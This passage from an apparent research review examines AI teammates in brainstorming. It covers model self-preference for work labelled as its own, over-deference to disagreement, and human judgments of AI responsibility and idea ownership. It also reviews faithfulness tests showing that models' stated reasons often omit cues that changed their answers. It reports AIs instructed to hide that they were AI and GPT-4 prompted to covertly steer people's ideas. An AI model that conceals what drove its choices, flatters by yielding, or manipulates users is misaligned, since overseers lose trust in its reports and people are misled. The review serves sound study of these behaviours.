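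Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. GPT-5.5's were 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3's were 0.67 points lower. But models that scored their own selections highly also tended to have selections that other judges scored highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average advantage for a model's own selections fell to 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the average effect was not significant when the analysis allowed each judge its own level of bias. That analysis also showed large differences between judges, so a particular AI teammate may still have a bias that doesn't show in the average.

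Labels had a much clearer effect. The researchers matched selections that a judge had rated about equally, then described each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Selections with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten models rated selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, Claude Opus 4.7 raised scores for work labelled as its own and left the others about the same, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

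Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had edited to even out the style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. Effects this small would mostly matter when a group chooses between ideas of nearly equal merit. They are also averages, and a shift in a score does not translate directly into a higher chance of selection.

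Both tests compared the model with another model, but an AI teammate often competes with people. Chae and colleagues report that in earlier work models preferred text labelled as an expert's or a human's to text labelled as a language model's. If so, a person's name on a rival idea could offset or even outweigh the "own" label. The names of particular models also matter. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11 to 51 percent when the labels were false. Gemini was responding to Claude's name, perhaps because of Claude's reputation, and can hardly have been favouring itself.

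Removing names does not always make a comparison blind, because wording can reveal the author. Mahbub and Feng (2025) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced models' preference for their own text. The preference recovered when they removed stylistic differences more completely, which suggests that models can also recognise their own text by its content. A group that rewords the AI's ideas before asking it to judge them may therefore remove only part of the bias.

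### Keeping an idea when someone wants to change it

Baer and Brown found that people who feel they own an idea often resist cuts to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) ran a roughly comparable test on four mid-tier models in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. A model wrote a text that broke one of its instructions, for example by leaving out a required word. The researchers then proposed an edit that a program had confirmed would fix the mistake without causing another. Either the model that wrote the text decided whether to accept the edit, with the original conversation still in its context, or a different model decided in a new conversation.

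Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3 percent of these correct edits, and the other models rejected 20.4 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the writing models to 2.7 points more. The comparison is also imperfect because it was between different models, and some are stricter than others. The edits also did not concern anything like the merits of a creative idea. Still, the experiment showed no sign of the defensiveness that a teammate might expect from a human author. In 38 of the 39 cases where a writing model rejected an edit, it gave a flaw in the edit as its reason, although stated reasons need not be the real causes.

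Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did find that a model reconsidering a choice was more likely to keep it when the choice was visible. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy, and then asked again. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their choices more when they could see them.

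The effect seems to depend on whose answer it is. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another language model, seeing that answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma also wasn't simply copying what it was shown. In a separate test with very easy questions, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one, and Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time. Kumaran and colleagues interpret Gemma's tendency to keep its own answer as a drive for self-consistency. In the terms of the earlier dispute, this is a disposition that depends on authorship, but it lasts only while the earlier answer remains in the conversation.

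### Giving an idea up when someone disagrees

In the same experiments, Gemma also often yielded to advice. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched 85 percent of the time if that answer was hidden and 39 percent of the time if it was visible. An ideal reasoner choosing between two answers should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. But with its answer hidden, Gemma usually followed an adviser with 60 percent accuracy unless its own confidence was above about 92 percent. It also tended to follow advice no better than a coin toss when its confidence was below 77 percent.

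Opposing advice reduced Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice raised it by roughly the right amount. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. The advice consisted only of an answer and a stated accuracy, with no argument. In a brainstorm, a teammate might therefore change the AI's choice just by saying that another idea is better, although the experiment used factual questions and had no human advisers.

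Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied both tendencies in debates between copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, saw one other copy's response and answered again. Where the two had disagreed, the researchers counted how often a copy adopted the other's answer, which they call conformity, and how often it kept its own, which they call obstinacy. They then repeated the debates without labels showing which response was whose. The change in the gap between the two rates measures the effect of the labels:

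identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy, with labels) − (conformity − obstinacy, without labels)

On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other copy's answer in 80 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19 percent. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. The gap between the two rates was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without, and the identity bias is the difference between those gaps, 0.584. A positive bias means that the labels pushed the model towards the other copy's answer. Choi and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and task, and 18 had a positive bias. Both exceptions were with Mistral 7B.

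When the researchers removed the labels from Qwen's medical debates, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one 64 percent less often, but corrected wrong answers only 15 percent less often. The labels had therefore made it yield when it was right, with little benefit in corrected mistakes. If the same happens with ideas, an AI that drops its proposal after an objection may not have found the objection convincing.

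These results don't necessarily contradict Gemma's persistence, because the experiments made different comparisons. Kumaran and colleagues showed or hid the model's own answer, whereas Choi and colleagues kept both answers visible and removed the names. A model can be more likely to keep its answer when it sees it and still give in too easily to someone who disagrees. The two studies also used different models, and the debates included the other copy's full response.

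### Claiming credit and accepting blame

People also signal a stake in an idea by claiming credit when it succeeds and avoiding blame when it fails. To test whether models do this, Okada and colleagues put their copies of Llama-3.3-70B into 400 pairs. On each turn both members chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint and shared the reward or the loss. Each member then rated who was responsible, from 0 (entirely the partner) to 1 (entirely itself). The researchers compared these ratings with those of 764 people who did the same task.

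People claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, while the model claimed only 0.031 more. The model chose the midpoint, which splits responsibility equally, in 74 percent of its ratings. A teammate would see little self-serving behaviour in these ratings, though this may partly reflect a habit of giving answers near the middle of the scale.

The model's ratings were also a poor guide to how it would act. People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences when choosing tended to have a smaller self-serving gap. This link was weaker in the model and disappeared when the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners' choices were. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports to oversee AI agents. How an AI shares credit for an idea may not show whether it will push for its own next time or give way when someone objects. However, the experiment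 paired one model with itself, and responsibility for a joint outcome is only loosely related to ownership of an idea.

### What a teammate can infer

By Dennett's standard, "it wants its own idea to win" is a poor description of the models in these experiments. It fits the higher scores they gave to work labelled as their own, and Gemma's tendency to stick to its answer when that answer was visible. But a colleague with that goal would probably also resist edits and hold out against unsupported disagreement, and the models mostly did neither. Their behaviour is often easier to predict from what is in the conversation than from an assumed lasting goal.

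If a model sticks with its idea, that is therefore an unreliable sign of attachment, because it may become less persistent once its earlier messages or the author's name are removed. Giving way is also an unreliable sign of open-mindedness, since disagreement alone can cause it. It is still somewhat informative, because Gemma switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. A group could test whether a reason matters by telling the AI only that someone disagrees, then giving it a specific reason in a separate copy of the conversation. If the AI gives way equally often in both cases, the reason probably made little difference.

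A group that tests whether an AI favours its own ideas by asking again in a fresh conversation should also reorder the ideas. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the order of two summaries reversed GPT-4's preference 25 percent of the time and Llama 2's 89 percent of the time. Newer models may be steadier, but a single answer could still depend on the order of the list. What a group learns about one AI's habits may also not apply after the software switches to another model.

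## What people conclude about an AI teammate's motives and about whose idea it is

Few groups will stop a meeting to show their AI the same ideas in a fresh conversation, so most will judge it by what it writes in the chat, much as they judge a colleague. Researchers have tested parts of this judgement: whether people notice that a teammate is an AI, whom they hold responsible when a person and an AI work together, and whether they still feel an idea is theirs after an AI has worked on it. Researchers have done much less work on what people think an AI wants.

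### Whether people notice that a teammate is an AI

Office software usually labels the AI, but experiments that leave the label out show how much people can learn from the conversation alone. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people chatted by text for ten minutes in groups of three, without being told that a teammate might be an AI. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AIs. Each group ranked items for surviving a crash landing in extreme cold, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or developed a movie plot.

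Each AI had either a supportive persona, which encouraged the others and looked for consensus, or a contrarian one, which questioned assumptions and challenged whatever the group was starting to agree on. Both wrote casually, made occasional small mistakes and had instructions never to reveal that they were AIs. About every 25 seconds, each AI checked the chat and had an even chance of posting, which made its timing irregular, like a person's. Afterwards, participants marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They recognised 30.8 percent of the AI teammates, but also mistook 27.6 percent of the human ones for AIs.

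Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, examined 1,572 such judgements by 786 people. This later paper appears to draw on the same 905 participants, so it is not an independent replication. It measures how well people distinguished AIs from humans with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

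The hit rate is the share of AI teammates that people called AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human teammates they called AI. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and calling 69 percent of AIs and 31 percent of humans "AI" gives a d′ of 1. Participants called 31.7 percent of AI teammates and 27.6 percent of human teammates AI, which gives a d′ of about 0.12. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from just below 0 to 0.26, so participants may have done no better than guessing.

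In groups with two humans and one AI, a statistical model identified the AI from the wording and timing of chat messages 95 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The AIs used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Participants relied on other clues and misread some of them. They were less likely to suspect teammates whose messages scored as more conversational, although in these groups teammates with higher scores were more likely to be AIs. They also tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but reply speed did not reliably distinguish the AIs from the humans.

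The statistical model had an advantage because it learned from many groups for which it was given the right answers. Participants had one short chat and no reason to look for an AI until the chat was over. People who expect an AI, or who have worked with the same one for weeks, might do better. General knowledge of AI did not seem to help, at least among the 349 participants for whom the researchers had a score.

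These results suggest that in a text chat, people have few signs to help them tell a fluent AI's messages from a colleague's, though they don't need to detect the AI if it is labelled. "I really think we should keep this one" reads the same whether a program or a person with a stake in the idea wrote it.

### What people notice about an AI's aims

Participants could not tell that the teammate was an AI, but they did notice the manner its prompt had produced. On a seven-point scale, they rated the supportive AIs 5.8 for supportiveness and the contrarian ones 4.5. For how much conflict the AIs caused, they rated the supportive ones 2.5 and the contrarian ones 4.3. They also trusted the supportive AIs more (5.6 compared with 4.9).

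However, the same behavior can come from different aims. In the movie task, the contrarian AI was supposed to challenge any plot the group began to agree on. A teammate could easily have concluded that it disliked that particular plot or wanted its own plot to win. The ratings measure how supportive or conflict-prone the AI seemed, but not what people thought its aim was.

The personas still affected the groups. People who worked with one other human and a contrarian AI reported psychological safety about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower than people in all-human groups did. Psychological safety is the feeling that they can speak up or take a risk without being punished. Independent raters also scored these groups' discussions lower, and scored discussions with one supportive AI higher. The main effects remained when Yan and colleagues accounted for how well each participant had detected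 the AIs. In the survival task, though, people who had worked with a contrarian AI and another human improved their own rankings more than people from all-human groups did. The movie task showed no such gain. A teammate that seems hostile to everyone's ideas can therefore still be useful, at least when the task has a right answer.

*Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) comes closer to testing whether people notice an AI's agenda. The researchers asked 180 people to solve one practical problem alone and another after a chat with GPT-4. They prompted GPT-4 to support one side of an issue, such as automating work or keeping people in their jobs, for some participants and to see both sides for others. They then had GPT-4 score each final idea from 0 to 10 according to which side it favoured. Ideas averaged 7.5 after a chat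 with an AI that supported the high-scoring side, 3.7 after a chat with one that supported the low-scoring side, and 5.9 when people worked alone.

People did not seem to know how much the AI had swayed them, since their sense of its influence was unrelated to the measured change in their ideas. The effect varied by topic, and the two sides made no clear difference on economic questions, where many participants already leaned strongly one way. GPT-4 took part in the chats and scored the results, although its scores agreed closely with those of three human raters on a sample of the economic ideas. Participants had about five minutes and no personal stake in the problems, so some may simply have accepted what the AI offered.

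Guo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote about social media with an AI that suggested text. The AI was biased for or against social media, and its bias appeared in what people wrote and in their answers to a later survey. Neither experiment directly tests whether people can name an AI's goal, and someone can recognize an AI's bias but still underestimate how much it has influenced them.

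People may also not look for a goal behind what an AI teammate does, since it is natural to assume that a program has no stake in the outcome. The experiments on self-preference found little sign of a lasting goal, but whoever writes the prompt can give the AI an aim, as Guo and colleagues did with a single sentence. People who have ruled out a motive will then explain the AI's behavior some other way.

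Bayes' rule shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an AI keeps steering a group towards ideas that use one company's product, and that this is ten times as likely if somebody instructed it to as if nobody did (all numbers here are invented). A teammate who first gave such an instruction a probability of 0.30 should now put it at 0.81, while one who began at 0.02 should only reach 0.17 and would still think the steering was probably a coincidence. To reach even odds, the first teammate needs evidence that is 2.3 times as likely with an instruction as without one, and the second needs evidence that is 49 times as likely.

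The same assumption, that an AI wants nothing for itself, could make its opinion seem more neutral than it is. If the engineer argues against the designer's idea and in favour of his own, the others will probably allow for his self-interest. They may not do so when the AI makes the same argument, even if a label in the conversation or a line in its prompt has biased its judgement. In that case, the assumption may be correct, but it leads the group to overlook the bias.

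### Who people hold responsible

People are willing to treat an AI as acting on purpose when they are told its purpose. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants read a short story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and its human user had each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame. In one experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In the second, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, the AI decided by itself to seek power and hacked the accounts to get it.

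| Who decided | AI as cause | Human as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose goal and method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Human chose goal, AI chose method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose goal and method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants shifted responsibility from the user to the AI when the AI chose the method. Whether the AI was also pursuing its own goal made little difference. Participants may have cared more about who decided to break the law than about why, although an experiment with just over 50 people per version could have missed a modest difference. The story also told them what the AI was thinking, which a real teammate would have to work out from its behaviour.

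In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants also saw the developer as a strong cause. This reduced how responsible they held the user, but not how responsible they held the AI.

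These stories all make clear who did what, but in group work it is often unclear. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested what people conclude when they can't tell who made a mistake. Across four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled loan applications at a bank and made an error, such as discriminating against applicants. The first member was always human, and the second was either human or an AI. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

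The human received 7 to 14 more points when the partner was an AI than when it was a person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 points when they had worked with an AI and 45.3 when they had worked with a person. This is surprising because people often shift blame away from themselves, and participants could easily have blamed the AI.

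Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy could account for the shift. Participants saw the AI as less free to decide for itself, and so held the human more responsible. Neither their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind nor a threat to their self-worth explained the result. As with the experiments on rejected edits, the analysis does not rule out another cause. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and all four used imagined loan decisions.

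People assigned the AI more of the responsibility in most of the hacking stories and less of it in the loan stories. The AI's autonomy may explain the difference. People may hold the AI responsible when they know it made the crucial choice, and the human responsible when they know the AI followed orders or don't know who was at fault. The two sets of experiments asked different questions about different mistakes, so nobody has tested this explanation directly.

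Responsibility for the remote host plan could easily become unclear if the designer proposes it, the AI adds a checklist, the engineer rewrites the schedule, and the plan fails three months later. If the loan results carry over, people would mostly blame the designer and the engineer. They might blame the AI more if the chat showed that it had picked the plan over its teammates' objections. These experiments all concern harm, so credit for a success may work differently. In the game Okada and colleagues used, people claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures.

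### Treating an agent as a colleague's territory

People may also connect an AI's ideas with whoever set it up. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) gave 30 people in 14 teams a shared text editor for a week. Anyone could create an AI agent by describing its role, expertise and skills, and everyone could see, use and edit every agent. The agents posted suggestions as comments and could not change the text themselves.

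The teams created 39 agents. The activity logs, which cover all but one team, show eleven updates to agent profiles, ten of them by the agent's creator. In all but two teams, members described agents and their tasks as belonging to their creators. One participant said of a teammate, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Another did not want teammates to change an agent without its creator knowing, in case the creator came back to find it different.

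This resembles the territorial behaviour that people show over their own ideas, but the participants were not territorial about what the agents produced. Teammates freely used one another's agents. In 31 of the 60 cases where a suggestion replaced existing text, someone other than the comment's author inserted it. The participants therefore seem to have treated an agent as personal and its suggestions as common property.

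Eleven updates is a small sample, and people may have left other agents alone because they worked well enough. Participants had also built these agents themselves, whereas an AI that comes with the office chat program has no obvious creator in the group. When an agent does have one, treating it as that person's territory could affect which ideas the group chooses. If the engineer wrote the profile of the agent that proposed an idea, a colleague who wants to drop the idea may worry about offending him. If the agent keeps pushing the idea, it could then look as if the engineer is claiming the idea as his own, even if he has never read it.

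Lehmann and colleagues conclude that teams fitted the agents into their existing habits of authorship and control rather than treating them as team members. This may help explain why, in the experiment by Zercher and colleagues, AI ownership of a decision improved team climate only when people saw the AI as a teammate. A group that sees the AI as somebody's tool may find it odd for the AI to own a decision. However, a better climate doesn't show that members thought the AI cared about the decision.

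### Whether people still feel that an idea is theirs

People can feel less ownership of an idea when an AI contributes to it. In the brainstorming experiment with GPT-4, people rated their ownership of the final idea on a five-point scale, with statements such as "The answer was fully my idea". The average was 3.87 when they worked alone. After a chat with the AI, it was 2.59 if the AI shared their values, 2.68 if it was neutral and 2.98 if it held opposing values. The differences between the three kinds of AI were not significant, so most of the drop seems to have come from working with an AI, whatever its values.

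People who feel less ownership of an idea aren't necessarily mistaken. If the AI supplied half of it, they would be right to disagree that it was fully theirs. Ownership ratings therefore combine a report of who did the work with a feeling about the result. Some participants described such a feeling, including one who wrote that the AI had made it easier to think but that they were less proud of the answer.

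Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) found in *Partnering with Generative AI* that how the AI takes part also matters. They asked 486 people to invent a new use for a car feature, such as a camera or a sensor. One group worked without an AI and another chatted freely with GPT-4.1. In the other three groups, people first wrote a short idea. GPT-4.1 then rewrote it in one group, suggested improvements in another, and offered analogies and asked questions to help people develop it in the third. People rated how much the idea felt like their own on a seven-point scale, and four experts from a car manufacturer rated how original and useful the ideas were.

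| What the AI did | Ownership | Quality of idea | Mental workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.11 | 2.68 | 57.4 |
| Asked questions | 5.71 | 2.96 | 60.0 |
| Made suggestions | 5.24 | 2.78 | 58.3 |
| Rewrote the idea | 5.03 | 3.11 | 40.9 |
| Chatted freely | 4.99 | 2.70 | 50.0 |

People felt significantly more ownership of their ideas when the AI asked questions than when it rewrote their ideas or acted as an ordinary chatbot. They did not feel significantly more ownership with the AI that made suggestions than with the rewriting AI or the chatbot. Ideas that the AI rewrote had the highest average quality but were more alike than the ideas people developed by answering questions.

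The researchers read 20 conversations from each AI group to see what people had added. When the AI rewrote the idea, 90 percent simply accepted its version. Yet people in that group rated their ownership of the idea at about 5 out of 7 on average, above the middle of the scale. Writing a short first idea may be enough for people to feel that the polished version is largely theirs, even when the AI wrote almost all of it. If so, the designer and the AI's other teammates could disagree about whose idea is on the board.

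These results partly fit the theory of how people come to feel ownership, because questions leave the person in control and make them do more of the thinking. But mental workload accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ownership. The questionnaire also asked whether people had made substantial contributions, so a lower score partly reflects that the AI did more.

Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with 640 people who invented products for university students. People again felt more ownership of their ideas when the AI asked them questions than when it rewrote their ideas. In a new version, people chose among the AI's suggestions over several rounds. They felt even less ownership, 1.33 standard deviations below people who answered questions. Groups that choose from a shortlist prepared by an AI may therefore not feel that the result is theirs. The participants all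 worked alone, though, and a group that argues over a shortlist may become more attached to what it picks.

An AI's competence and initiative can also affect how people see a colleague's work. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people videos of a meeting in which a team lead worked with colleagues and an AI. Some participants took the lead's point of view and others a coworker's. They generally rated ownership of the work higher when the AI was less competent or took less initiative. The experiment was small and the meeting was staged, but it suggests that a capable AI that volunteers ideas may reduce both the recognition people get and their own sense of authorship.

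A weaker sense of ownership could make selection easier. In the experiments by Baer and Brown, people with little investment in an idea were more willing to accept cuts to it. A designer who developed her plan with an AI may therefore defend it less when the group wants to drop it. She may also put less work into the plan if the group picks it. None of the experiments with AI followed an idea that far, so both effects are guesses.

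### Reading an AI's attachment to an idea

These experiments measured whether people recognised an AI, whom they held responsible and how much they felt an idea was theirs. Neither these experiments nor the IdeaMap pilot asked people whether an AI was attached to an idea and then checked the answer, so how accurately people judge an AI's attachment to an idea seems to be untested.

To find out, researchers could instruct one AI to champion an idea because it was its own, a second to support whichever idea had the best evidence, and a third to write enthusiastically about everything. After a brainstorm, teammates would say which ideas they thought the AI was attached to and why. The researchers could then calculate d′ for attachment, as Yan and colleagues did for identity. People might detect attachment better than identity, since they noticed the difference between the supportive and the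 contrarian AIs. But they could mistake enthusiasm for attachment, as in the worked example with the talkative AI.

An AI without such instructions is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance whether it favours its own ideas. Researchers could first measure self-preference in several models, then check whether teammates see more attachment in the models with more self-preference. A fair test would also put people in the AI's place, with the same instructions and the same text chat. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that attachment is hard to detect in a text chat, whether a person or an AI is typing.

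## How an AI's stated reasons relate to the causes of its choice

When a group can't tell from an AI's behaviour why it favours an idea, the group can ask it. Suppose the AI in the invented session backs the rotating remote host and says that the plan costs nothing, that the team can try it next week, and that it shares the work fairly. These may all be good reasons to choose the plan, but the AI may have chosen it because it was first on the list or because of the name beside it.

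### How a model produces its reasons

Because a language model bases each new word on the text before it, it matters whether the reasons come before or after the choice.

A model that uses a chain of thought discusses the ideas in writing before it names its pick. The pick depends on text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the choice, but it may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. If the name beside an idea has already determined the choice, the model can still write a paragraph about cost and fairness that has no effect on it.

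*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model's reasoning tends to reflect how it reached its answer when it needs the reasoning to do the task. It also cites a separate finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the intermediate steps, but it can probably pick one idea out of fourteen without them.

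Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning by altering the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as inserting mistakes or substituting meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same with the filler, the model did not need the reasoning. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that even reasoning the model needs can leave something out. For example, the designer's name might lead the AI to look harder for strengths in her plan. Those strengths would then decide the choice, and the rationale would list them without mentioning the name.

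If a teammate asks an AI to explain a choice it has already made, the AI writes its reasons with that choice already in the conversation, so those reasons cannot have caused it. They may draw on the same information that did, or they may just be the best case the model can make for the choice. Models can also argue for answers they did not choose, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had them do in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to check their method.

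Some systems reason at length in text that the user doesn't see, then show a short answer or a summary. The summary can leave out a cause that the hidden reasoning mentions, and it will usually also lack any cause the hidden reasoning omits. A group that reads only the summary cannot tell whether a missing cause appeared in the hidden reasoning.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the steps in the written reasoning correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used. When an AI explains why it chose an idea, its explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what caused the choice. Plausibility is how good the reasons seem to people. Chen and colleagues base it on whether the reasons are factually correct and logically coherent.

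A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. "It costs nothing" may be true and sensible but have played no part in the choice, while "I chose it because it was first on the list" is a bad reason that could be entirely faithful. Teammates can judge only plausibility by reading the rationale. Researchers cannot easily interpret a model's internal mechanisms, so they usually assess faithfulness by looking for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

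### Changing something that should not matter

The standard test plants a cue that should not affect the answer and checks whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used multiple-choice questions and followed these steps:

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
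3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the answer the cue pointed to.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 that pass step 4. If a model switches its answer on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the cue in 21 of those 30 cases, its rate is 70 percent. The other 70 questions don't count, because the cue did not visibly change the answer and the model may have had no influence to report.

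Some switches may happen by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt, and argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive. Young used settings meant to reduce this variation, but ran each version of a question only once.

### Swapping authors and list order

Chae and colleagues did half of this test for ideas. They changed only the author label and found that models scored work higher when it was labelled as their own. The other half of the test is to read the reasons the models give for their scores.

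For the invented session, a researcher could give the AI all fourteen ideas in a new conversation and ask for the best three, with reasons. The researcher would run two versions of the prompt 50 times each, one attributing the remote host plan to the designer and the other attributing it to the AI itself. The wording and order of the ideas would stay the same.

Suppose the AI picks the plan 30 times when it is labeled as the designer's and 42 times when it is labeled as the AI's own. A gap that wide would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such tests, so the label probably made a difference, and it accounts for roughly 12 of the 42 choices. Suppose also that the AI gives authorship as a reason in 3 of the 42 rationales. Even if all three belong to the 12 choices that the label changed, the AI reported the label's influence in only a quarter of them. The other 39 rationales might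 discuss cost and fairness, and none would look suspicious on its own.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as mentioning the label. Arcuschin and colleagues count a remark that an attribute is "not a factor" as a mention, but they don't count repeating the attribute from the prompt. Authorship can be relevant, such as when the designer has spent years working remotely, so the prompt should tell the AI to judge the ideas only on their merits.

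To test list order, the researcher keeps the labels and shuffles the ideas many times, then checks whether the AI picks the plan more often when it is near the top. Repeating some runs without asking for reasons is also useful. *From Plausible to Actionable* reports that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so asking for reasons might also change the choice.

*Position* (2026) describes the reverse test, which changes whatever the reasoning called decisive and checks whether the model's answer changes as that reasoning implies. If the AI says it chose the remote host because the plan costs nothing, the researcher adds a cost and asks again. If the AI picks the plan just as often and still cites its low cost, cost was probably not the cause. If it still picks the plan as often but now cites its fairness, the result is less clear, because either reason might have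 been enough.

### How often models mention the cue

Early experiments found that models' stated reasoning could omit what influenced their answers. Young reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed that cues such as an answer attributed to an authority figure systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes early experiments with the same result when researchers reordered the options.

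Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, when a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time.

Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not clearly higher for larger models.

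DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent this time, up from 39. That does not show that it became more honest, because Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies may have used different standards for what counts as acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. The two methods sometimes gave very different results:

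| Cue | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search first |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models seem to have mentioned the professor almost every time, but Claude often did not think the mention affected the answer. The cue about an earlier choice matters most for an AI teammate, because it resembles a model seeing its own earlier support for an idea. Claude judged that the models acknowledged this cue least. The sixth cue, which moved the favoured answer to the top of the list, changed only 186 answers. Young left it out of this comparison because it added no text for the phrase search to find.

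*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used almost the same cases to compare the models' reasoning with the answers they showed the user. Words related to the cue appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning in 93 percent of cases, but in none of its 819 answers.

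This comparison relied only on keywords, and some, such as "consistent" and "source", also appear in ordinary reasoning. The reasoning was much longer than the answers, so it had more chances to contain a keyword. The prompt also asked the models to select one answer, so some may have left out the cue only to be brief. A group that asks its AI for reasons might hear more. Still, a model's final answer is not a reliable summary of its reasoning.

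The experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues are closer to idea selection, because the models judged applicants. Seven models decided whom to interview, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. The researchers changed one attribute of an application at a time and looked for attributes that affected decisions but were seldom given as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When changing the religion flipped its decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses.

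In one pair of applications with identical finances, Claude rejected the first, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, then approved the second, saying that good credit outweighed the same debt. Each rationale would look reasonable to someone who read only that one. An AI could treat an idea the same way, describing the remote host plan as a burden on volunteers under one name and as a good way to involve people under another. However, a difference of 3.7 points also means the attribute had no effect on most decisions, and the researchers excluded many attributes because the models did cite them.

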